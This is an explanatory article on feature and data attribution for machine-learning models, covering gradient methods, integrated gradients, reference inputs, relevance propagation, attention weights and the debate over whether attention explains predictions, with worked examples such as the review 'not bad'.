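# Feature and data attribution at the level of tokens, examples and datasets

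## What an attribution explains, and at what level

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's behaviour with numerical scores for how much parts of the input or training data contributed to it. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, such as the words of a film review that a model has labelled "positive". Data attribution scores the parts of the training data, such as the thousands of older reviews from which the model learned to apply that label. Researchers use these scores to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, or to trace a false statement back to the training text it came from.

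### Models, probabilities and gradients

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The German word "Energieinhalt", for example, is split into three tokens. To write text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs again on the longer text. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the rest of the computation is arithmetic.

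A classifier has fewer possible outputs, such as "positive" and "negative". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of the same textbook, give an example that counts six features of a review and adds them up with weights. Each word from a list of positive words adds 2.5, and each word from a list of negative words subtracts 5. Their sample review totals 0.833. This total is the log-odds of "positive", ln(p/(1−p)). Unlike a probability, log-odds can be any real number, and 0 means an even chance. Converting 0.833 to a probability gives p = 1/(1 + e^−0.833), or about 0.70.

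Attribution is nearly trivial for that classifier. Anyone can work out from the weights that the review's three positive words contributed 7.5 and its two negative words contributed −10. Nobody can do the same with a modern neural network, because the effect of one word depends on the other words through many layers of computation. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

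Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With the numbers above, the loss is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 1.11 if it was "the". A training example is one item the model learns from, such as a passage of text or a review with its correct label. The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps against this gradient. Feature attribution uses a different gradient, that of an output with respect to the input embeddings, with the parameters held fixed.

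### Two choices inside one word

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one notation for feature and data attribution. A model f gives the output f(x) for an input x with features x₁ to x_d. Feature attribution gives each feature a score φᵢ(x), and data attribution gives each training example a score ψⱼ(x). The paper also includes a third kind, which scores internal components such as neurons. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution more loosely, as the influence of each "training entity" on the "model behavior". This looseness is useful because it leaves open which entities and which behavior to study.

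An attribution gives scores to units of credit, which might be tokens, sentences, training examples, or whole sections of the training corpus. The scores account for an output, called the explained behaviour, which might be one predicted token, one label, or the average loss over a dataset. People use the word "level" for both the unit and the behaviour, which causes confusion. "Example-level attribution" can mean explaining a single prediction, where the example is the model's input and the credit may go to its tokens. It can also mean scoring individual training examples, in which case the behaviour may be the error rate over an entire test set. For a classifier trained on 10,000 reviews, the first meaning gives 20 scores for a 20-token review, while the second gives 10,000 scores, which may explain a result measured over thousands of reviews.

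*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) objects to taxonomies that list "example-based", "local" and "global" side by side, because these aren't values of the same property. It separates scope from the unit of explanation. A local explanation concerns one prediction, or its close neighbourhood, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour across the data as a whole. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) classes both important input words and influential training examples as "local", which is consistent with this distinction because both account for a single prediction.

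The behaviour to be explained should be chosen as carefully as the unit. A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and a single score for the whole answer can hide that different sentences came from different places. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, therefore mark the start and end of the part of the output to be explained. At a much broader level, someone who wants to know which documents made a model good at mathematics may use its score on a mathematics benchmark as the behaviour. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that a benchmark samples one facet of a capability and does not define it. A high attribution score for a document is then evidence about the benchmark, and only indirectly about mathematics.

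The table classifies some common methods by both choices, based on how people usually run them. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, appear twice because the players can be words or training examples.

| Method | Unit of credit | Explained behaviour | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Input token, pixel or table column | One prediction | Sensitivity of the output to a small change in the unit |
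| Attention weights | Input token | One prediction | Weights the model itself computes when it combines tokens |
| Shapley values on the input | Input token or larger piece of the input | One prediction | Average change when the unit joins a subset of the others |
| LIME | Word or larger piece of the input | One prediction | Coefficient in a simple model fitted to the real one |
| Shapley values on the training data | Training example | Performance on a test set, or one prediction | Average change when the example joins a subset of the training data |
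| Influence functions | Training example | Loss on one test input, or on a test set | Estimated effect of leaving the example out of training |

Averaging feature scores over many inputs turns local explanations into a global one. Each feature must then be something that recurs across inputs, such as a particular word or a table column, rather than a token position, because the seventh token of one review is unrelated to the seventh token of another.

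### Units within the training data

Deng and colleagues list five units on the training side, from fine to coarse: the token, the concept, the sample (one training example), the group of samples, and the domain (a large named part of the corpus, such as code or news). Most of the literature scores samples. Work on groups often assumes additivity, meaning that a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. A unit normally has a positive score if it reinforces the behaviour and a negative score if it works against it.

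The "concept" row is the least settled. It covers key phrases, document sections and "contextual passages", and one of the two works cited for it, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores passages in a model's prompt. Those passages are input rather than training data, so the row falls partly under feature attribution and partly under data attribution.

Some methods can use more than one unit of attribution. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) ranks whole training samples, then scores the tokens within them by comparing each token's log-probability under two updated copies of the model. The high-scoring tokens were first-person narration in samples that matched the output's style, and descriptive phrases such as "centered on the city of Rome" in samples that matched its content. The method does not determine whether a user should want attribution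 to samples or to tokens.

### Three techniques on both sides

Zhang and colleagues argue that feature and data attribution differ mainly in perspective and share their techniques, of which they count three.

Perturbation means changing or removing a unit and measuring how the output changes. For inputs, occlusion covers a patch of an image with a grey square and runs the model again. For training data, leave-one-out removes one example, retrains the model and compares the results. Removing units one at a time misses their joint effects, which Shapley values account for by testing each unit with many different subsets of the others. This takes a lot of computation in both settings because n units have 2ⁿ subsets, but it takes more for training data because each subset requires a training run, rather than the single run of the model needed for a subset of input words.

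Differentiating the output with respect to the input takes one or a few passes through the model, whereas perturbation needs at least one run per feature. For training data, the simplest gradient method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, once on a training example and once on a test input, and takes the dot product of the two. If the dot product is positive, a small training step on the example also lowers the loss on the test input. Other methods add up gradients along a path. Integrated gradients, which attributes to features, follows a path from a reference input that stands for "nothing present" to the real input, and TracIn, which attributes to training data, follows the parameters from the start of training to the end.

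Linear approximation switches units on and off at random, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model whose coefficients, one per unit, are the attribution scores. LIME does this with pieces of an input. Datamodels do it with training examples, so each recorded output requires a separate training run.

The three categories overlap, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, since LIME and datamodels both use perturbations to fit their linear models. Some methods, including data valuation by reinforcement learning and reading attention weights off a model, fit none of the three. "Gradient" also covers two different derivatives. Zhang and colleagues discuss an opposing view, that the fields have done well separately and that each has its own natural comparisons. Data attribution, for example, is naturally compared with other ways of choosing a small training set. Still, feature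 and data attribution both face heavy computation, random variation between runs and joint effects, and a fix for one is at least worth trying on the other.

Removing an input feature is harder to define than removing a training example. A word in a review, for instance, could be replaced with a gap, a neutral filler, or an average over other words that might have appeared there. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between feature methods to hidden choices of this sort, and conclude that no feature method is free of assumptions. They also warn against reading the scores as causal effects in the world. Most methods measure associations relative to some reference distribution, so interpreting a contribution as a cause requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

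### Sources that caused an output and sources that support it

The word "source" is similarly ambiguous for training data. Suppose a model answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers", and a user asks for the source. Worledge and colleagues use this example to distinguish two kinds of source. A corroborative source supports the answer, whether or not the model ever trained on it. An encyclopaedia page that gives the figure would qualify. A contributive source is a training document without which the trained model would have behaved differently. Another model that gave the same answer would have the same corroborative sources but could have entirely different contributive ones.

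They also define "behaved otherwise" in two ways. The first, used by most existing methods, is a change in the loss on the answer, which can happen without any change in what the model writes. The second, their alternative, is a change in the answer's meaning. A document counts as contributive if the model without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", because the original figure doesn't follow from that answer, but not if the model would answer "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original.

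Current practice mixes the two requests. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods that score documents by their contribution to a generated text. Some methods use loss gradients, some use the model's internal states, and some use only overlap in wording. A pure overlap score is the same whichever model wrote the text, so it measures support. It is evidence about cause only if supporting documents tend to be the ones that influenced the output.

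The training passages that most influence a model's answer are often not the ones that state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters and looked for the sources of 5,415 facts. They compared BM25, a classical keyword search, with their own gradient-based method, TrackStar. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, BM25 was better at finding ones that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if a supporting sentence always came first, was 0.592, against 0.365 for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. BM25's sentences raised it by 0.41% on average and TrackStar's by 0.90%, while sentences that the dataset marks as stating the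 fact raised it by 0.52%. When the search covered the full training corpus of 365 million passages, the increases were 0.83% for BM25 and 2.11% for TrackStar.

It is often possible to see why a passage that doesn't state the fact was influential. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, and TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model may have guessed from the first name. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten most influential sentences for a fact, 66% contained just one of the entities involved (only "Paris", say, for a fact linking Paris and France) and 19% contained both.

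The one-step test measures what a passage adds at the end of training. It stands in for measuring what would have changed if the passage had been absent from the start, which is infeasible because it would require retraining a model of this size for every candidate. The test also probably favors TrackStar, which uses gradients from that same final point. A fact that the model learned early leaves only a small gradient by then, so the passages that taught it may rank low. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar selected came closer to the supporting passages as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap measured on an 8-billion-parameter model may be larger than the gap for today's largest models.

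### Faithful and plausible scores

Most people who ask where an answer came from expect to see a passage that states the fact, which is a reason to be careful when an attribution points to one. A score is faithful if it matches what affects the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to people. Lyu and colleagues show with two extreme cases that neither property implies the other. A printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation made of the words people say they would rely on themselves would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

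Implausible scores are therefore hard to interpret. If an explanation of a sentiment classifier puts most of the credit on "the" and "a", the method may have failed, or the model may really depend on those words because of an accident in its training data. Plausible scores are riskier because readers see no reason to check them further. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give almost no attention to "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions, so a user who looked only at the attention weights would have thought the model was unbiased.

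Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, and in practice researchers define it by whatever test they run. Lyu and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, insist that such a test should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Faithfulness alone isn't sufficient. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into candidate units, points out that faithful scores on badly chosen units may still mean nothing to a human reader.

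### A two-word example

Negation is a standard example of interacting features. Jurafsky and Martin give the rule that "love" in a review signals a positive opinion unless "don't" comes before it. A smaller example is the review "not bad", given to a sentiment classifier that behaves as follows.

| Words present | Log-odds of "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
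| "not" | −1 | 0.27 |
| "bad" | −3 | 0.05 |
| "not" and "bad" | +2 | 0.88 |

The attribution explains the log-odds of "positive" for this one review, assigns credit to the two words, and uses the empty review as the reference input. Each word alone makes the classifier more negative, but together they make it positive.

Gradient methods also need values for words that are partly present, although no such text exists. Let a stand for "not" and b for "bad", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let

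f(a, b) = −a − 3b + 6ab.

This function reproduces all four rows; with both words present it gives −1 − 3 + 6 = 2. Other smooth functions would pass through the same four values, but this is the simplest. Its last term is 6 when both words are present and zero otherwise, so it belongs to neither word alone. A method that scores only the two words must still assign the 6 to one of them or split it between them. Treating the phrase as a single unit would avoid this problem, but we would learn nothing about the separate words.

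## Scoring input tokens with gradients

Gradient methods score a token by how fast the model's output changes as the token's embedding changes. They differ mainly in where they take the gradient and how they turn it into scores.

### From an output to one score per token

The user first chooses a single number to explain. For a language model, this is usually the log-probability of one token or its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score of an image class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) also use logits in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, because the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the model is very confident. They note that logits miss the parts of a network that raise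 one token's probability by lowering the logits of other tokens.

The next step is to run the model on the input and then backpropagate, applying the chain rule from the output back through each layer to the embeddings. Llama 3.1 8B embeds each token as 4,096 numbers, so each token gets 4,096 derivatives.

The last step is to combine those derivatives into one score. One option is the norm (the length) of the gradient vector g, √(g₁² + g₂² + …). Another is its dot product with the embedding x, g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …, which is the usual form of "gradient times input" for text. If a token's embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (3, 4), the norm is 5 and the dot product is 6 − 4 = 2. Changing only the embedding, to (−2, 1), leaves the norm at 5 but makes the dot product −2.

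The gradient norm is the output's rate of change in the direction that increases it fastest. It has no sign, so it can't separate words that support a label from words that count against it. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

Which of the two works better depends on the model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested both on classifiers whose important tokens they knew in advance. They added examples to two sentiment datasets and a toxicity dataset in which made-up tokens determined the label. The trained classifiers must have been using these tokens, because they got nearly 100% of such examples right, while classifiers that had never seen the tokens got 50%. They then counted how many of the top-scoring tokens were planted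 ones.

On BERT, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), the norm found 87% to 100% of the tokens that set the label across nine combinations of dataset and rule, while the dot product found 29% to 59%. On an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token after another, the dot product was better in most cases. When a single token set the label, the dot product found it every time on the LSTM, while the norm found it 95%, 100% and 37% of the time on the three datasets. A third option, the plain average of the derivatives, did badly on BERT, finding 34% to 46%. These figures come from one training run per model. The test only checks whether a method finds the tokens, so the norm isn't penalized for failing to show which label a token supports.

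### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan and colleagues introduced plain gradients as a way to explain deep image classifiers. Near a given image, a network is approximately a linear model whose weights are the gradient, so they interpreted the gradient as they would a linear model's weights. Each pixel's score is its largest absolute derivative across the colour channels.

They tested whether the resulting maps locate objects, using a network trained on 1.2 million labelled images without any object positions. They took the top 5% of pixels by score as a sample of the object and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation method to classify the rest. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image, this method located the object wrongly in 46.4% of images. The winning system, which was trained on object positions, was wrong in 29.9%.

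Maps of plain gradients look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that the derivatives for one pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. The method averages the gradients over n copies of the input, each with different random noise added. For an image classifier, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies changed little. The authors judged the maps by eye, so their results are evidence that SmoothGrad makes the maps more plausible, but not that it makes them more faithful.

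### Where a single gradient misleads

The function for "not bad" was f(a, b) = −a − 3b + 6ab. Its derivatives are −1 + 6b for "not" and −3 + 6a for "bad", so the gradient at the full review, where a and b are both 1, is (5, 3). Gradient times input is also (5, 3), because both inputs equal 1. The scores sum to 8, but the output is 2.

Here, each score is the effect of removing one word while the other stays. Without "not" the output falls from 2 to −3, and without "bad" it falls from 2 to −1. But the scores aren't shares of the output, because each includes the whole interaction of 6, which is therefore counted twice. SmoothGrad doesn't help, since the derivatives change linearly and the noise averages out to give (5, 3) again.

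A gradient can also be far too small to reflect a feature's contribution, a problem known as saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for the output of 1, even though it is the function's only input. Similarly, ten glowing adjectives in a review may push the probability of "positive" so close to 1 that the gradient for each adjective is negligible.

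### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient over a straight path from a reference input x′ to the real input x, and multiply by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output, i is one coordinate of the input, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

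The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the changes in F along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends.

For "not bad", the path from the empty review has a = b = t, with t running from 0 to 1. The derivatives along it are −1 + 6t and −3 + 6t, which average to 2 and 0. The scores are therefore (2, 0), which sum to the output of 2. They differ from (5, 3) because, on average along the path, the other word is only half present. Each word gets half of the interaction, so "not" scores −1 + 3 and "bad" scores −3 + 3. Removing "bad" would still change the output by 3, but its score is zero because its own negative effect and its half of the interaction cancel.

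Completeness doesn't determine how to split the interaction. A path that adds "not" before "bad" gives them scores of −1 and 3, while the opposite order gives them 5 and −3, and both pairs sum to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a different path, which preserves completeness but may lose that symmetry.

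The choice between log-odds and probability matters more for integrated gradients than for a single gradient. In a two-class classifier, switching to probabilities multiplies every plain gradient score for a review by the same factor, so the ranking can't change. With integrated gradients, the factor differs at each point on the path. The probability that "not bad" is positive rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and if we explain that probability, the scores become about 0.41 and −0.03. Bastings and colleagues found that this choice made a real difference only for integrated gradients.

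In practice, implementations replace the integral with an average over m steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum with F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. With their formula, which takes the gradient at the end of each step, the scores for "not bad" sum to 2 + 6/m. One step gives 8, the same as gradient times input, 20 steps give 2.3, and 60 steps give 2.1, which is within 5% of the correct total of 2.

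### Choosing the reference input

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a model's outputs on an input and on a reference, so the scores depend on the reference. If the reference for "not bad" is the one-word review "bad", then "bad" stays constant along the path and scores 0, while "not" scores 5, the whole rise in output from −3 to 2. If the reference is "not", then "not" scores 0 and "bad" scores 3. Each set of scores is correct, but each compares the review with a different text.

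People can change the reference without noticing. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made a copy for pixel values from −1 to 0 by adjusting only the constants in the first layer. The two networks make the same predictions and have the same gradients, but gradient times input gave different maps for them, as did integrated gradients with an all-zero reference. Zero means white in the second encoding, so the reference had changed from a black image to a white one.

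Using the darkest pixel value in the dataset as the reference fixed this, but when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard showed up in the maps. Shifting the reference by the same pattern would have left the scores unchanged, so the experiment suggests that a reference should be specified in terms of what it depicts. Even with a sensible reference, some features can't receive credit. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by pixel values never gives credit to a black ball if black is encoded as zero.

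Text has no obvious counterpart to a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero vector for each token. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but no real text has such an input. Bastings and colleagues compared references on BERT, using the log-odds. When a single token was planted in long film reviews, integrated gradients found it 59% of the time with the zero vector, 28% with the padding token, and 99% with the mask token, which hides words during BERT's training. The mask token was usually the best reference, but on harder rules it still did much worse than the simple norm.

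One option is to choose a reference on which the model's output is close to neutral, which makes the scores easier to read as contributions to the output itself. Another is to average over references drawn from the training data, which Sarpong and Commey list among the common choices. Averaging the three sets of scores for "not bad" gives about 2.3 for "not" and 1 for "bad", which sum to the output for "not bad" minus the average output for the three references. The scores then depend on the collection of references instead of one arbitrary text, and computing a full path for each reference multiplies the amount of computation.

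### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value back through the network, dividing it at each neuron in proportion to what each input contributed. If two inputs contributed 6 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 10, they get 12 and −2. LRP has many variants, and Sarpong and Commey note that one of them equals gradient times input on networks built only from max(0, ·) and weighted sums without constant terms. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for networks with identical outputs. For example, two networks can both compute max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) for non-negative inputs, with the first subtracting the 1 in an early layer and the second in the last layer. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the basic LRP rule gives (2, −1) for the first network and (1.5, −0.5) for the second, while integrated gradients from zero give (1.5,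 −0.5) for both. LRP's inconsistency is a flaw if the explanation should depend only on what the network outputs, but less clearly one if it should reflect how the network computes that output.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al., 2016) scores regions of an image rather than pixels. The late layers of an image network contain coarse grids, each recording where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive values. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a blurry map of the regions that support the class. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) adapts the approach to language models by combining gradients from the attention layers with those layers' measure of each token's relevance.

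### What the methods cost

| Method | Forward and backward passes | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 of each | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 1 of each | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 of each | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty review | Usually 20 to 300 of each | 2 | 0 | 2 |

LRP and Grad-CAM also need one forward and one backward pass. The number of passes grows with the number of outputs explained, not with the length of the input, though a longer input makes each pass slower. Scoring the prompt separately for each token of a 200-token answer takes 200 backward passes with plain gradients, and 10,000 with integrated gradients at 50 steps. All these methods need access to the model's internals, so users can't run them on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

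### Uses in images, medicine and translation

Early on, researchers mostly used these methods to look for errors or surprising patterns. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In their example, the method attributed the prediction to visible lesions, with positive scores around the edges and negative scores inside, which suggests that the network relied on the boundary. Such maps have also exposed flaws in models. Bastings and colleagues cite medical image classifiers that had learned to use doctors' marks on the images.

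Integrated gradients showed that a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need reasonably linked "total number" to numeric answers. The network also linked the name "charles" to yes/no answers, which is unreasonable. When "good morning ladies and gentlemen" was translated into German, the method attributed "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and".

These are single examples that match what a reader would expect, so they are weak evidence of faithfulness. A case from chemistry is stronger evidence. Several atoms in a molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues investigated and found a design fault that made the network treat those atoms alike.

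*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared gradient methods with perturbation methods and simplified models on three text classification tasks, including sentiment, and three kinds of network. Gradient methods did best overall on tests that included faithfulness, consistency and agreement with human annotations. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) also preferred a gradient method, integrated gradients, on a small sentiment classifier, but judged the explanations by inspection and reported no measurements.

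### Results on language models

Results on larger language models are less favourable to the classic methods. Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on completing facts, answering questions about a passage and classifying film reviews. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the measurement keeping only those tokens. The table gives the difference between the two results, so higher is better.

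| Method | Facts | Passage questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient was close to random on all three tasks, and even averaged attention weights beat integrated gradients on each. The norm's success on BERT may therefore not carry over to other settings, though these results don't contradict it, since the model, the tasks and the test were all different.

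The best method in the table is the one the paper proposes. It carries the direction that represents the target token back through the network, replacing the nonlinear parts with linear approximations, and borrows one of its rules from a version of LRP for transformers. It needs one forward and one backward pass. On the passage questions, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for a method that runs the model again for each component it scores.

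Huang and Chan found smaller differences between methods. They tested Llama and Mistral models on five datasets. They hid words at random, with probabilities based on the words' scores, and kept the expected number of remaining words equal across methods. When high-scoring words were more likely to stay, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients all beat random scores on average, but no method was clearly best, and most had an advantage only when more than half of the words remained. When high-scoring words were more likely to be hidden, integrated gradients did no better than random scores on one of the two models. Huang and Chan ran integrated gradients with only 16 steps to save memory, which may have worsened its results.

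Attribution is also harder for models that write out their reasoning, because a prompt can affect the final answer through the intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the scores for each generated step into a graph, so that credit can pass from the answer through the reasoning to the prompt. The paper applied this to five existing attribution methods, using two models with 8 billion parameters and two question-answering datasets. In 40 comparisons that tested faithfulness by removing sentences from the input, the graph version was more faithful every time, by 11% on average.

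## Reading token influence from attention weights

Attention weights take less computation to obtain than gradients, because a transformer already computes them when it processes text. Researchers have long read them as influence scores, but a weight describes only one step inside the model, and a token's effect on the output also depends on the rest of the computation.

### How an attention head works

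A transformer keeps a vector for every token and updates it in each layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. To update token i, a head multiplies the tokens' vectors by three learned matrices. This gives a query qᵢ for token i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for every token j that the head can use. The weight on token j is

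αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a query. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and applies a last matrix to the sum. In encoders such as BERT, a token can draw on the whole text. In decoders, the kind of transformer behind chatbots, it can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

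A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times its transformed value vector, so the length of that vector matters as much as the weight. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these products in BERT. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, had very large weights but short vectors, so it contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and 0.06 with its attention weight.

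In decoders, the first token usually gets the largest attention weights. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention in a typical prompt on the marker that opens the text. A head's weights must sum to 1, so even a head with nothing to contribute has to put its weight somewhere. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that this works because a head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths, so a head that puts its weight on a short vector leaves the current token nearly unchanged.

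The opening marker still affects the model's computation. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from Gemma 7B, a small change of wording, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", altered the other tokens' vectors much more than it did with the marker present. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent evidence that the first token carries global information that affects the output. An ablation test could therefore give the marker a high score, even though no reader would regard it as a source of the answer.

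Attention weights also don't account for information that can stay at a position because each layer adds the heads' output to the token's existing vector, through the residual connection. After several layers, each vector is a mixture of many tokens, so a large weight on position 7 in layer 20 may be on information that has little to do with the seventh word.

### The 2019 dispute

Mixing was already a problem in models with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained classifiers in which an LSTM processes a text and one attention layer takes a weighted average of the LSTM's states. They argued that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

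On long film reviews, an LSTM's attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the difference, because its state at each word also depends on the other words.

They then changed the weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. For many texts, a search also found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both. Hospital records of diabetic patients were an exception. Moving the weight away from a few telling words changed the prediction, probably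 because those words decide the label.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second test because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, whereas a model computes its weights with a trained component. For a 179-word review, the search was free to adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. The model's actual weights can also be meaningful even if other weights are possible.

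Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Those classifiers hardly needed attention, so they couldn't settle the question. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the model from eight random starting points. For hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between these runs, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.

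Next, they trained a complete model, the "adversary", to copy the original's predictions with different attention weights. It succeeded on long film reviews, where its F1 was 0.905 and the original's was 0.902. The divergence between the two models' weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar divergence.

Finally, they used each set of weights in a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark important words, the classifier should perform better with them.

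| Weights used | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

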